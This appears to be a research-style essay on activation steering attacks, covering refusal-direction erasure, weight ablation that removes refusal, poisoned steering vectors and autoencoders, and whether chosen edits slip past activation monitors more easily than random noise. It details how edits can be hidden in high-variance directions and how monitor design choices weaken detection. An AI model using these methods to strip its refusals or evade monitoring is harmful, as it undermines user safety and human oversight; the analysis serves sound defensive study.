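# Activation steering attacks on language models, and whether they are harder to detect than random perturbations

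## How a model's activations can be edited, and who could do it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into a reply. The prompt and the model's weights, the billions of stored parameters that training produced, stay the same. Researchers developed the method to control tone and topic and to study how models work, but attackers can use it too. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a suitable change to the activations can suppress much of that refusal.

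One claim about activation steering is that a change designed for its effect is harder to detect than a random change of the same size. Judging this claim requires some knowledge of activations and of who could alter them.

### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token in the model's fixed vocabulary has its own integer. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) gives the typical vocabulary size as between 10,000 and several hundred thousand tokens. The model replaces each integer with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token from then on. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, each vector has 1,600 numbers.

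The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total for each token is the residual stream. Later papers credit this view of the architecture to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). From here on, "activation" means the vector for one token at one layer.

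After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from those probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). It appends that token to the text and repeats the process. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred repetitions, and an attacker could edit the activations during any of them.

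Interfering with a model is easy because every layer works by adding a vector to a running total. A person can add another vector in the same way, and all later layers will compute with it.

### The basic edit

In its simplest form an activation edit is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation the model computed, v is a steering vector and h′ is what the next layer receives. The vector v sets the direction of the push and the number α sets its strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, call this the most basic steering approach, and most of the fancier ones are elaborations of it.

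Whoever makes the edit also chooses the layer, the tokens, and whether to edit only while the model processes the prompt or at every token it generates. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) found that editing at every step worked with a smaller strength α than editing only during the prompt. When they took a strength that worked for the prompt alone and applied it at every step, one model got stuck in repetitive loops.

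Two words are enough to make a steering vector. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. When they added the difference to the model's activations, it continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". With a similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without it.

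Two words differ in many ways besides the property being studied, so most later work averages over sets of texts. This method, called difference-in-means, subtracts the mean activation on texts that lack the property from the mean activation on texts that have it.

Suppose each activation has only two entries. Two cheerful texts have activations (4, 5) and (6, 1), with mean (5, 3). Two gloomy texts have activations (1, 0) and (3, −2), with mean (2, −1). The steering vector is the cheerful mean minus the gloomy mean, which is (3, 4), and its length is 5. If a new text has activation (5, 0), adding the steering vector with α = 0.5 gives (5, 0) + (1.5, 2) = (6.5, 2). The edit has length 2.5.

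That is a chosen edit, meaning that somebody selected its direction for its effect. A random edit of the same length could be (−2, 1.5), which moves the activation to (3, 1.5). This particular edit is at right angles to (3, 4), so it makes the text neither more cheerful nor more gloomy. Researchers call two edits of equal length norm-matched.

### The refusal direction

The same method works on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction. From these candidate vectors, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate validation set while changing other behaviour least. They did this for each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion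 parameters.

Adding the vector at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

To get the opposite effect they erased the direction:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and r̂ · h measures how much of that direction the activation h contains. If the refusal direction were the toy vector (3, 4), r̂ would be (0.6, 0.8). The activation (5, 0) would then contain 3 units of it, and erasing them would leave (3.2, −2.4). Unlike addition, which shifts every activation by the same amount, erasure shifts each activation by however much of the direction it contains, which can be zero.

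Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer and token, then tested the models on 100 harmful instructions that the models otherwise almost always refused. With the direction erased, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers.

One direction probably has such a large effect because the model computes something like "this is a request to decline" around the end of the instruction and writes it into the residual stream, where later layers use it in composing the reply. Without that signal, they process the request as they would a harmless one. Arditi and colleagues found some support for this in a prompt-based attack on one small model. Appending a nonsense string that defeats refusal also reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. This is only weak evidence because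 it comes from one string on one model.

Later work complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were geometrically distinct, although steering along them produced much the same behaviour. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two other complications. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, so a model under attack may still represent a request as harmful while it answers. The families are a problem for defenders because a monitor that checks one known direction could miss an edit along another.

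Defenders use these edits too. Chen and colleagues trained a system that pushes a model's activations back towards refusal when a prompt has bypassed the model's refusals, and it cut the success rates of six kinds of prompt attack to mostly below 5%. Detecting an edit is therefore not enough to show that an attack has taken place.

### Who has the access

An ordinary user of a commercial chat service cannot edit a model's activations. The user sends text, the company's computers turn it into activations, and text comes back. Fort notes that access to commercial models is normally limited to the input tokens.

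Editing activations gives an attacker much more power than choosing tokens. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 lets the attacker set about 16 bits, while editing a single activation of 512 entries at 16 bits each lets them set 8,192, though the model probably does not use them all. An attacker who cannot edit activations directly generally cannot get the same effect with a prompt, because most edits have no prompt that would reproduce them. Fort lists two exceptions, systems that feed retrieved documents to the model as ready-made vectors and systems that insert images that way, where whoever controls the inputs gets some control over activations.

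That leaves three kinds of people who could make an edit.

The first is anyone running an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for download. This person can read and change every number in the model, so they hardly need activation edits. Arditi and colleagues showed that a one-off change to the weights has exactly the same effect as erasing the refusal direction, r̂, at every step. The change removes the component along r̂ from the output of each weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the computing cost less than $5.

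The altered Qwen 7B answered 79% of a standard set of 159 harmful requests, a share called the attack success rate. For Llama-2 7B, the rate was 23% with its default system prompt and 80% without it, and someone running the model privately can leave the prompt out. General ability fell very little. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9 before the change, though scores on a truthfulness test dropped by a couple of points.

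An activation edit still has two advantages. It leaves the weights file unchanged, so the file's checksum still matches, and the user can switch it on for one request and off for the next. Neither matters much to someone attacking a model on their own machine, because they have nobody to hide from. Detection becomes a serious question when someone other than the person making the edit relies on the model.

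For example, a supplier of steering vectors could offer one that does its advertised job and also weakens refusal. People already share these vectors. Aidakhmetov and colleagues point out that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, loads a downloaded vector with a single option, and that ready-made vectors for well-known models are available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

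The software for using these vectors has few safeguards. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight steering libraries and found that none had digital signatures or hash checks. All eight allow a plugin to read and write the residual stream at any layer, and four can run arbitrary code when loading a file. Arbitrary code is a more serious risk than steering, because a supplier whose code runs on the victim's machine could replace the whole inference program, the software that feeds text through the model, and edit anything.

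An add-on component can also carry the edit. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) tampered with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into more readable features and then rebuilds it. Their version introduced small errors in the rebuilt activation that made three language models insert a harmless line of code nobody had asked for. The component's supplier needs no access to the model after publishing the file.

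The remaining case is a host, a company that runs a model on its own servers for customers. The host controls the weights, the program and the activations, and the customer sees only text. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offers steering of two Llama models as a paid service, in which customers request the edits. A host that steered a model without telling its customers, or an intruder on its servers, would use the same technique.

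### Who might notice

An edit that is obvious to one observer can be invisible to another, so "harder to detect" means little unless the observer is specified.

A statistical test compares the activations in a given run with those recorded in normal runs. This is the most direct check, and it requires the same kind of access as the attack, so a host could run it but its customers could not.

A model's self-report is its answer when someone asks whether its activations were edited. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) argues that models can monitor some of their own activations. But the edit may affect the answer, because the model under attack is the one giving it.

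People and automated checks that see only a model's output can detect that it answered a harmful request, but not whether an edit, a prompt trick or poor safety training was responsible. Arditi and colleagues used two automated checks, a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and a separate model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe.

For any of these, the usual way to measure performance is to give each run a suspicion score and see how well the scores separate edited runs from unedited ones. Suppose four unedited runs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four edited runs score 4, 5, 7 and 8. A detector that flags every score of 5 or more catches three of the four edited runs. It also flags one of the four unedited runs, which makes its false-positive rate 25%. Raising the threshold to 7 lowers the false-positive rate to zero, but the detector then catches only two edited runs.

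AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random edited run scores higher than a random unedited one. The example has 16 pairs of edited and unedited runs, and the edited run scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector with a good AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. If a service has a million runs a day and 100 of them are edited, a detector that catches all 100 at a false-positive rate of 1% also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so 99% of its warnings are wrong. A fair comparison of chosen and random edits therefore uses the same observer and false-positive rate for both, and measures which kind goes undetected more often.

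## Why a chosen edit might be harder to detect than random noise

Two separate arguments support the claim that a chosen edit is harder to detect than a random one of the same size. First, a chosen edit can be smaller and still have the same effect, because all of it lies in directions that contribute to that effect. Second, if the chosen edit lies in directions where activations already vary a lot, a statistical test may not distinguish it from ordinary variation.

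Only the argument about direction supports the claim as worded. A chosen edit has a larger effect than a random edit of the same length, but this efficiency doesn't make it harder to detect. It helps an attacker avoid detection only if the attacker uses it to make the edit shorter.

### A shorter edit for the same effect

Suppose a behaviour, such as refusal, depends on one score, w · h, where h is the activation and w is a fixed list of weights. Adding an edit e to h changes the score by w · e. If the edit has length r and points in the direction of w, the change is r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. No edit of length r changes the score more.

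A random edit spreads its length over all d dimensions. The squared components of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, and they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The component along w is therefore typically about 1/√d. A random edit of length r typically changes the score by r‖w‖/√d, and half of the time the change is in the wrong direction.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two widely used open models, have activations with 4,096 entries. A random edit must typically be 64 times (the square root of 4,096) as long as the chosen edit to move the score equally far, so almost any test would detect the random edit more easily.

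Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, built a steering vector to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. They measured its cosine with each of 320 random directions, where the cosine is the component of one length-1 vector along another. The 320 cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014, which matches the geometric prediction of 1/√d for this model's 5,120-entry activations.

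Luo and colleagues scaled every edit to disturb the model's output equally on unrelated prompts, then measured how far each edit moved the model's choices away from sycophantic answers. Random edits averaged 26.5% of the steering vector's effect. If only the component along the steering vector mattered, they would have moved choices toward and away from them equally often and averaged near zero. Disturbing this model in any direction seems to make its choices somewhat less sycophantic, so the factor of 64 is right for a single linear score but only a rough guide for a whole model.

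Chosen edits are not always small in practice. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that in Qwen and Llama models a large steering vector changed behaviour, while an edit scaled to the natural difference between two runs did not. An attacker who needs an unnaturally large edit loses part of the advantage over random noise.

### Hiding in directions that already vary

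Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so an edit of length 10 can be far outside the normal range in one direction and routine in another. The covariance matrix, Σ, records this variation. Rotating the axes to align with the principal components, along which the activations are uncorrelated, reduces Σ to a list of variances, one per axis.

Mahalanobis distance uses the variances to measure how unusual an activation is. For an activation h and an average activation μ, it is

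D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

This means dividing the deviation along each principal component by that component's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. A deviation of 3 counts as 3 on a component with standard deviation 1, but only 0.3 on one with standard deviation 10.

The same reasoning shows how visible an edit αv is to a defender who knows its direction and is looking for it. The defender computes a score a · (h − μ) for some list of weights a. Ordinary variation gives this score a standard deviation of √(aᵀΣa), and the edit shifts it by α(a · v). The ratio of shift to standard deviation is largest when a = Σ⁻¹v, and it then equals

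α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) uses this formula to argue that models could learn to detect edits. The formula assumes that normal variation is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with the same covariance for every prompt. Its μ is the activation expected for the particular prompt, which a real monitor would seldom know.

If v has length 1 and lies along an axis with variance λ, the formula simplifies to α/√λ. An edit of length 10 is therefore 10 standard deviations long where the variance is 1, but only 1 where the variance is 100.

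### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Activations have 1,000 dimensions and follow a Gaussian distribution. Ten dimensions have variance 100 and the other 990 have variance 1. Every edit has length 10.

A chosen edit along one of the high-variance dimensions adds 10²/100 = 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, on average. A random edit's squared component averages 100/1,000 = 0.1 in each dimension. The ten high-variance dimensions contribute 10 × 0.1/100 = 0.01 and the others contribute 990 × 0.1 = 99, so the random edit adds about 99 on average.

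A defender who knows nothing about the edit can test the total squared distance. Without an edit, the total averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, because every dimension adds its own noise. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about 1,107. The test then catches about 43% of the random edits but only about 1% of the chosen ones, which is no better than chance.

If the chosen edit instead lies along a dimension with variance 1, its squared shift is 100, slightly more than the random edit's 99, and the test catches about 44% of such edits. The chosen edit is then no longer harder to detect than the random one, even though it was chosen just as carefully.

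| Edit of length 10 | Squared Mahalanobis shift | Share caught by total distance | Share caught by a test for that exact direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, along variance 100 | 1 | about 1% | about 9% |
| Chosen, along variance 1 | 100 | about 44% | nearly 100% |
| Random | about 99 | about 43% | nearly 100% |

The last column uses the directional score from the formula above, again with 1% false positives. It does much better because it ignores the noise in the other 999 dimensions. No defender could achieve this figure for a random edit, since they couldn't know in advance which direction the attacker would draw. But anyone with the model can compute a refusal direction from a few hundred instructions, and a downloaded steering vector is already available in a file. A test built for the chosen variance-1 edit would catch nearly all copies of it and only about 1% of random edits, so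 for that defender the random edit is much harder to detect. Similarly, the model that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to report edits did not report most random vectors of the same length as the ones it had learned to report.

A chosen edit can also be harder to detect than a random one without using a high-variance direction, if some other directions have very low variance. Suppose ten of the 990 ordinary dimensions in the example had variance 0.01 instead of 1. The random edit still puts a squared length of 0.1 into each, but each now adds 0.1/0.01 = 10 to its shift. The total shift doubles to about 198, and the test catches about 96% of random edits. The chosen edit along a variance-1 dimension still has a shift of 100, and the test still catches about 44%. The random edit's shift depends on the average of 1/λ over all directions, which a few tiny variances can dominate.

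### Where real steering vectors lie

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of vᵀΣ⁻¹v for a refusal vector and for random vectors of the same length, where Σ is the covariance of ordinary activations. The available measurements are indirect and inconsistent.

The closest evidence comes from *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They trained steering vectors to reproduce the gains that reinforcement learning had given several models on reasoning tasks, then measured how much of each vector's squared length lay in the 10% of directions with the most variance. The share was 1% to 2% for the trained vectors on four scientific subjects, compared with an expected 10% for a random vector. When they confined the vectors to the top 30% of directions, accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

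This evidence suggests that chosen edits avoid the directions that would hide them best. But the vectors tested were not refusal vectors or difference-in-means vectors, and the comparison with random vectors also depends on directions outside the top 10%. The tested vectors could still be less visible than random ones if they also avoid the quietest directions, as in the last version of the example.

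An attacker may also have several effective vectors to choose from and could look for the least conspicuous. Cai and colleagues trained a series of vectors for one science task, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the eighth still reached 62.0% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for the first. Searching among these vectors would not have helped much, because all the ones shown lay outside the high-variance directions.

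Figures from Luo and colleagues suggest that their steering vector lay mostly along directions in which the model's activations vary most. They drew 320 random directions from the space spanned by the activations' eight leading principal components. The cosines between these directions and the steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.338. If a share f of the vector's squared length lies in that eight-dimensional space, the expected standard deviation is √(f/8). Solving for f gives about 0.91, or roughly nine-tenths of its squared length. This result covers one vector at one layer of one model, and its interpretation depends heavily on which texts were used to compute the principal components. If they were the same contrasting texts that produced the vector, the contrast itself would account for some of the variance.

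Fonseca Rivera and Africa report a milder figure for Gemma 2 9B. A vector extracted as the first principal component had a cosine of 0.287 with their concept vectors, compared with 0.002 for a random direction. The component therefore accounts for about 8% of a concept vector's squared length (0.287²), which is far more than chance but still a small part. The same caution about the source of the component applies.

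Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, expect the opposite. They think activations from texts that share a property should vary little along that property's direction, so an edit in that direction should stand out. This is why they chose Mahalanobis distance over ordinary distance.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because variance depends on which activations are included. Suppose activations for harmful and harmless requests each have standard deviation 1 along the refusal direction, and their averages are 10 apart. Within either group, an edit of length 10 along that direction is a shift of 10 standard deviations. In a dataset that is half harmful and half harmless, the gap between the groups raises the variance to 1 + 25 = 26, so the same edit is a shift of only about 2 standard deviations. In a service where 1% of requests are harmful, the variance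 is about 2 and the shift is about 7 standard deviations. A difference-in-means vector runs from one group's average to the other's, so mixing the groups evenly increases the variance along it. A defender who fits a baseline to a balanced safety dataset may therefore unintentionally make the attack harder to detect.

Tests that ignore the prompt can also miss a chosen edit. If an edit shifts a harmful request's activation by the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations, the result sits among the harmless ones. It is then more normal than the original, measured against ordinary traffic. A random edit of the same length would leave the activation among the harmful ones and add some noise. This is probably the best geometric argument that a chosen edit is harder to detect, but it requires the edit to land near the harmless average, and a stronger edit would overshoot.

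Other work suggests that good steering directions do not generally have high variance. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked best where the differences between paired examples pointed the same way. Activations clustered tightly along the line between the two averages for easily steered behaviours and spread out for harder ones. This fits the expectation of Vogels and colleagues, at least for vectors that work well. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives an example where the direction of greatest variance was nearly perpendicular to the one that controlled the behaviour. The theory in *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the direction separating refusal from compliance may have small variance, but the paper does not measure this.

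An attacker would like a direction with both a strong effect per unit of length and a lot of ordinary variation to hide the edit in, but these two properties seem to be unrelated. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, compared the 15 directions in which small changes to a steering vector altered the model's output most sharply with the 15 directions of greatest variance. The two sets overlapped about as little as two random sets would. So using a sensitive direction to shorten an edit does not make the edit any more or less likely to lie in a high-variance direction.

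### How the test is built

Whether an edit is detected can depend as much on how the defender builds the test as on which edit the attacker chooses. Estimating the variance in thousands of directions takes a lot of data, and the smallest variances are the hardest to estimate accurately. Because the test divides by these variances, large errors in the smallest ones make it unreliable. Designers therefore simplify the test, and their simplifications determine which edits it can detect.

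Vogels and colleagues keep only the leading principal components, enough to explain 40% of the variance in their main experiments. In this reduced space, they measure an activation's Mahalanobis distance from activations that show the target behaviour, and count it as normal if the distance is below the 95th percentile for that group. For each token, they then use the largest steering strength that keeps the activation within this limit. They do this to keep the text coherent, but the resulting edits also pass this test for normal activations.

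In open-ended tests of six models on harmful and harmless instructions, the method changed between 63% and 99% of the responses that had lacked the target behaviour. If no steering strength keeps an activation inside the boundary, the method uses the strength that comes closest, so some of the edits would have fallen outside it. A boundary at the 95th percentile also wrongly flags 5% of normal activations, which is far too many for an alarm that runs on every token.

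In the constructed example, ten high-variance dimensions hold about half of the total variance. Suppose the defender keeps those ten and drops the other 990, and both edits have length 50. A chosen edit along one high-variance dimension then has a squared shift of 25 against the noise of only ten dimensions, and a test with 1% false positives catches about 86% of such edits. The same test catches about 1% of random edits, because they lose almost all their length when the 990 dimensions are dropped. On the full 1,000 dimensions, a test with the same false-positive rate catches about 4% of chosen edits and nearly 100% of random ones, so dropping the 990 dimensions reverses which kind of edit is easier to detect.

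Another common simplification is to add a constant to every variance before dividing, which limits how much weight a low-variance direction can get. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a monitor for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. In the version of the example with ten very low-variance dimensions, adding 1 to each variance brings the squared shift to about 50 for both the random edit and the chosen variance-1 edit, so the chosen edit loses its advantage.

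TrajGuard also compares an activation's distance from a region of harmless activations with its distance from a region of harmful ones, so it is sensitive to the direction an activation moves as well as how far it moves. It stopped an average of 95% of attacks across 12 kinds of jailbreak, all delivered through the prompt, with a false-positive rate below 1.5%. An edit that pulls activations towards the harmless region could lower the monitor's score, and it is unclear how well TrajGuard would detect such an edit.

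These calculations all assume that the attacker ignores the monitor. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers who optimise against activation monitors can defeat some of them.

### What to hold equal

Any comparison of chosen and random edits has to hold something equal, and the choice of what to hold equal can determine the result in advance. In the original constructed example, where the chosen edit lies along a high-variance dimension and detection uses the full total-distance test, each choice gives a different answer.

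Norm matching gives both edits a length of 10, but the test detects about 1% of the chosen edits and 43% of the random ones. This difference comes entirely from the edits' directions, and it disappears if the chosen edit lies along a dimension with variance 1.

When edits are matched by effect instead of length, the chosen edit can be much smaller than the random one. To change a linear score as much as a chosen edit of length 10, a random edit in 1,000 dimensions typically needs length 10 × √1,000, or about 316. Its squared shift is then about 99,000, which any sensible test would detect. The chosen edit is therefore harder to detect even along a variance-1 dimension, where it had no advantage at equal length.

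Matching by statistical distance gives both edits the same Mahalanobis shift, so the total-distance test catches them equally often. But to reach the random edit's shift of 99, the chosen edit needs a length of about 100. This makes it easier to detect with a simpler test that measures only the Euclidean length of h − μ, which would catch almost every chosen edit and little more than 1% of the random ones.

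"Effect" needs a definition too. Luo and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far an edit changes the model's probabilities for the next token. For a small edit of strength c along v, it is approximately

½ c² vᵀFv,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the output responds in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv, so norm-matched edits can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of every edit until its KL divergence on neutral prompts fell between 0.09 and 0.11.

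This matching makes edits equally disruptive, but not necessarily equally useful to an attacker. Azizi and colleagues found one Llama steering vector in which 2.6% of the squared length accounted for essentially all of the change in the model's output probabilities. Removing that part cut the disturbance to between a quarter and a third of its original size, and removing such parts made steering work better in all 25 of their text-generation tests. An edit can evidently disrupt the output a great deal without producing the intended behaviour.

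Detectability also depends on how the random noise is drawn. Most studies draw directions uniformly from the whole space, so the edit always includes directions in which activations normally vary little. Noise with the same covariance as ordinary activations is also random, but most of its length lies in directions where activations already vary a lot. In the constructed example, such an edit of length 10 has a squared shift of roughly 50 instead of 99, and the total-distance test detects it about one time in eight instead of nearly one in two. This kind of noise may also affect the model more. At equal KL divergence, the top 5% of the directions that Luo and colleagues drew from the eight leading components moved the score by at least 3.84, compared with 2.35 for the fully random ones and 4.23 for the steering vector.

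A random baseline that seems harmless in one model may have a fairly strong effect in another. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* found that Llama responded selectively to the steering direction for its task, while Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same size.

For a security question, it makes sense to compare chosen and random edits at the same attack success rate, because an attacker wants harmful requests answered and will use whatever edit length that takes. This is possible only if random edits can reach that rate at some length without reducing the output to nonsense.

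## Random and gradient-chosen edits that break refusal

Random edits can break refusal. One group reports success rates several times higher than another's, probably in large part because the two counted successes differently. A third group found that steering vectors built for harmless purposes can also weaken refusal.

### The Activation Steering Attack

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared random edits with computed edits of the same length. They tested random edits on 12 open models, using the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. For each request, they edited each layer separately, adding a vector whenever the model generated a token. This produced 2,800 edited replies from Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and 43,200 from all 12 models. Another language model,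 QwQ-32B, judged whether each reply was safe.

The random version of the attack draws every entry of the added vector from a Gaussian distribution. The gradient version starts from a target, an opening sentence that agrees to the harmful request. It computes the model's loss on that sentence, which is high when the model assigns the sentence a low probability. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of the activation, and keeps only the sign of each rate, which gives a vector of +1s and −1s. Both versions then rescale the vector in the same way.

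Gu and colleagues report two success rates. Best-layer success is the attack success rate at whichever single layer gave the highest one. Any-layer success is the share of requests for which the edit worked at one or more layers. They ran the gradient version on four models:

| Model | Best layer, random | Best layer, gradient | Any layer, random | Any layer, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (base) | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
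| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The Instruct models have had safety training, so they matter most here. At the best layer, the gradient version did much better on both.

The size of the gradient version's advantage is less certain, because the random figures come from a single seed, the number that determines which "random" values a computer draws. When Gu and colleagues tried three seeds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random edits scored 0.42, 0.56 and 0.65 at the best layer. The headline comparison used the lowest score. Using the average of 0.54 instead reduces the gradient version's lead from 0.41 to 0.28. On the Llama base model, the three seeds gave scores from 0.55 to 0.66, so the apparent fall from 0.69 to 0.64 could easily be noise.

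A computed direction can also do worse than a random one. When Gu and colleagues used a refusal as the target sentence, best-layer success on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 0.74 to 0.28, below the 0.45 for random edits. This is puzzling because the published formula adds the gradient of the loss. For a small edit, that would make the target sentence less likely, so a refusal should have been the better target. The results look more like those of an edit that subtracts the gradient. Either the formula is missing a minus sign or the edits are too large for the gradient to predict their effect.

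### Counting success at any layer

Any-layer success counts a request as broken if an edit at any single layer works, so the attacker gets 28 attempts per request on Qwen-2.5-7B and 32 on Llama-3.1-8B. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, 28 attempts would break about 76% of requests (1 − 0.95²⁸).

Real attempts are not independent. Gu and colleagues found that when an attack on a request succeeded at one layer, attacks at other layers tended to succeed too. A later version of the study, *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), reports that some requests are vulnerable throughout the model. Extra attempts therefore add less than the calculation suggests, but they still raise the success rate of random edits on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 45% at the best layer to 89% across all layers.

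Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. QwQ-32B's labels matched those of human annotators on 79% of a sample of 100 replies. If it wrongly marked 3% of safe replies as unsafe, independently each time, 57% of requests would have at least one false success across 28 layers, even if the attack never worked. The actual error rate may be lower, since the judge marked very few replies from the unedited Instruct models as unsafe. But edited models produce stranger text, which is probably harder to judge.

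The same problem affects a claim about combining attacks. Gu and colleagues paired their edits with GCG, an automated search for a nonsense string that defeats refusal when added to a prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GCG succeeded on 14% of requests alone and 93% when combined with the edits. But the 93% is an any-layer figure, and random edits without GCG reached 96% by that measure, though the replies in that test may have been longer. The increase from 14% to 93% is therefore weak evidence that the attacks strengthen each other.

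Best-layer success avoids most of this inflation and is the better measure for comparing random and gradient edits. It still somewhat overstates success, because Gu and colleagues picked the best layer using the same 100 requests on which they reported its success. An attacker who picked a layer in advance would probably do a little worse. The later version of the study also reports that the most vulnerable layer is unstable and changes when developers train the model to resist edits.

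### How large the edits are

Gu and colleagues describe their edits as small and "statistically aligned with the model's latent distribution". If both descriptions were right, the edits should be hard to detect. The claim depends on the rescaling step, which turns a draft vector δ into the edit

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ).

Here μ(h) and σ(h) are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of one activation h. Both are single numbers, unlike the average activation μ and the covariance matrix Σ used for Mahalanobis distance. The formula gives the edit the same mean and standard deviation as h.

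It also makes the edit exactly as long as the activation. For any vector x with d entries, the variance equals the average squared entry minus the squared mean. Rearranging gives

‖x‖² = d (μ(x)² + σ(x)²).

A vector's length depends only on its mean, standard deviation and number of entries. The edit δ′ and the activation h agree on all three, so the edit is as large as the activation itself (‖δ′‖ = ‖h‖).

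The edited activation is longer than either of them:

‖h + δ′‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖δ′‖² + 2 h·δ′ = 2‖h‖² + 2 h·δ′.

For a random edit, h·δ′ is close to zero if the activation's entries average roughly zero. The edited activation is then about 41% longer than the original and points 45 degrees away from it. If the entries have a sizeable mean, the edit points partly in the same direction as the activation, and the result is even longer, up to nearly twice the original length. A gradient edit has the same length as a random one, but the length of the result depends on the edit's angle to the activation.

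For example, take the activation (3, −3, 1, −1), which has mean 0 and length √20, or about 4.5. The edit (1, −1, −3, 3) has the same mean, standard deviation and length. Adding the edit to the activation gives (4, −4, −2, 2), which has length √40, or about 6.3.

Adding an edit with the same mean and variance as the original activation h doubles the mean to 2μ(h) and, for a random edit, roughly doubles the variance. A monitor examines the edited activation, so matching the edit's statistics to those of the original does little to hide it.

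Matching the mean and standard deviation would achieve little anyway, because two numbers describe very little of a vector with thousands of entries. Shuffling an activation's entries leaves both numbers unchanged but can put large values where the model normally has small ones, which Mahalanobis distance would detect. In the constructed example with 1,000 dimensions, a typical activation has length √1,990, or about 45. A random edit of that length adds about 1,970 to a squared distance that normally averages 1,000, so the total-distance test with 1% false positives would catch practically every such edit. The same test would catch only about 3% of equally long edits along a dimension with variance 100, so the direction of an edit matters far more than the rescaling.

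Gu and colleagues did not test a detector, so their experiments do not show whether either kind of edit is hard to detect. The experiments do show that rescaling helps keep the text coherent, as measured by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average perplexity was 886 for the original replies, about 623,000 for edited replies without rescaling and 702 for edited replies with rescaling. Unscaled Gaussian noise with 4,096 entries has a length of about 64, which was presumably far too long for many of Llama's activations.

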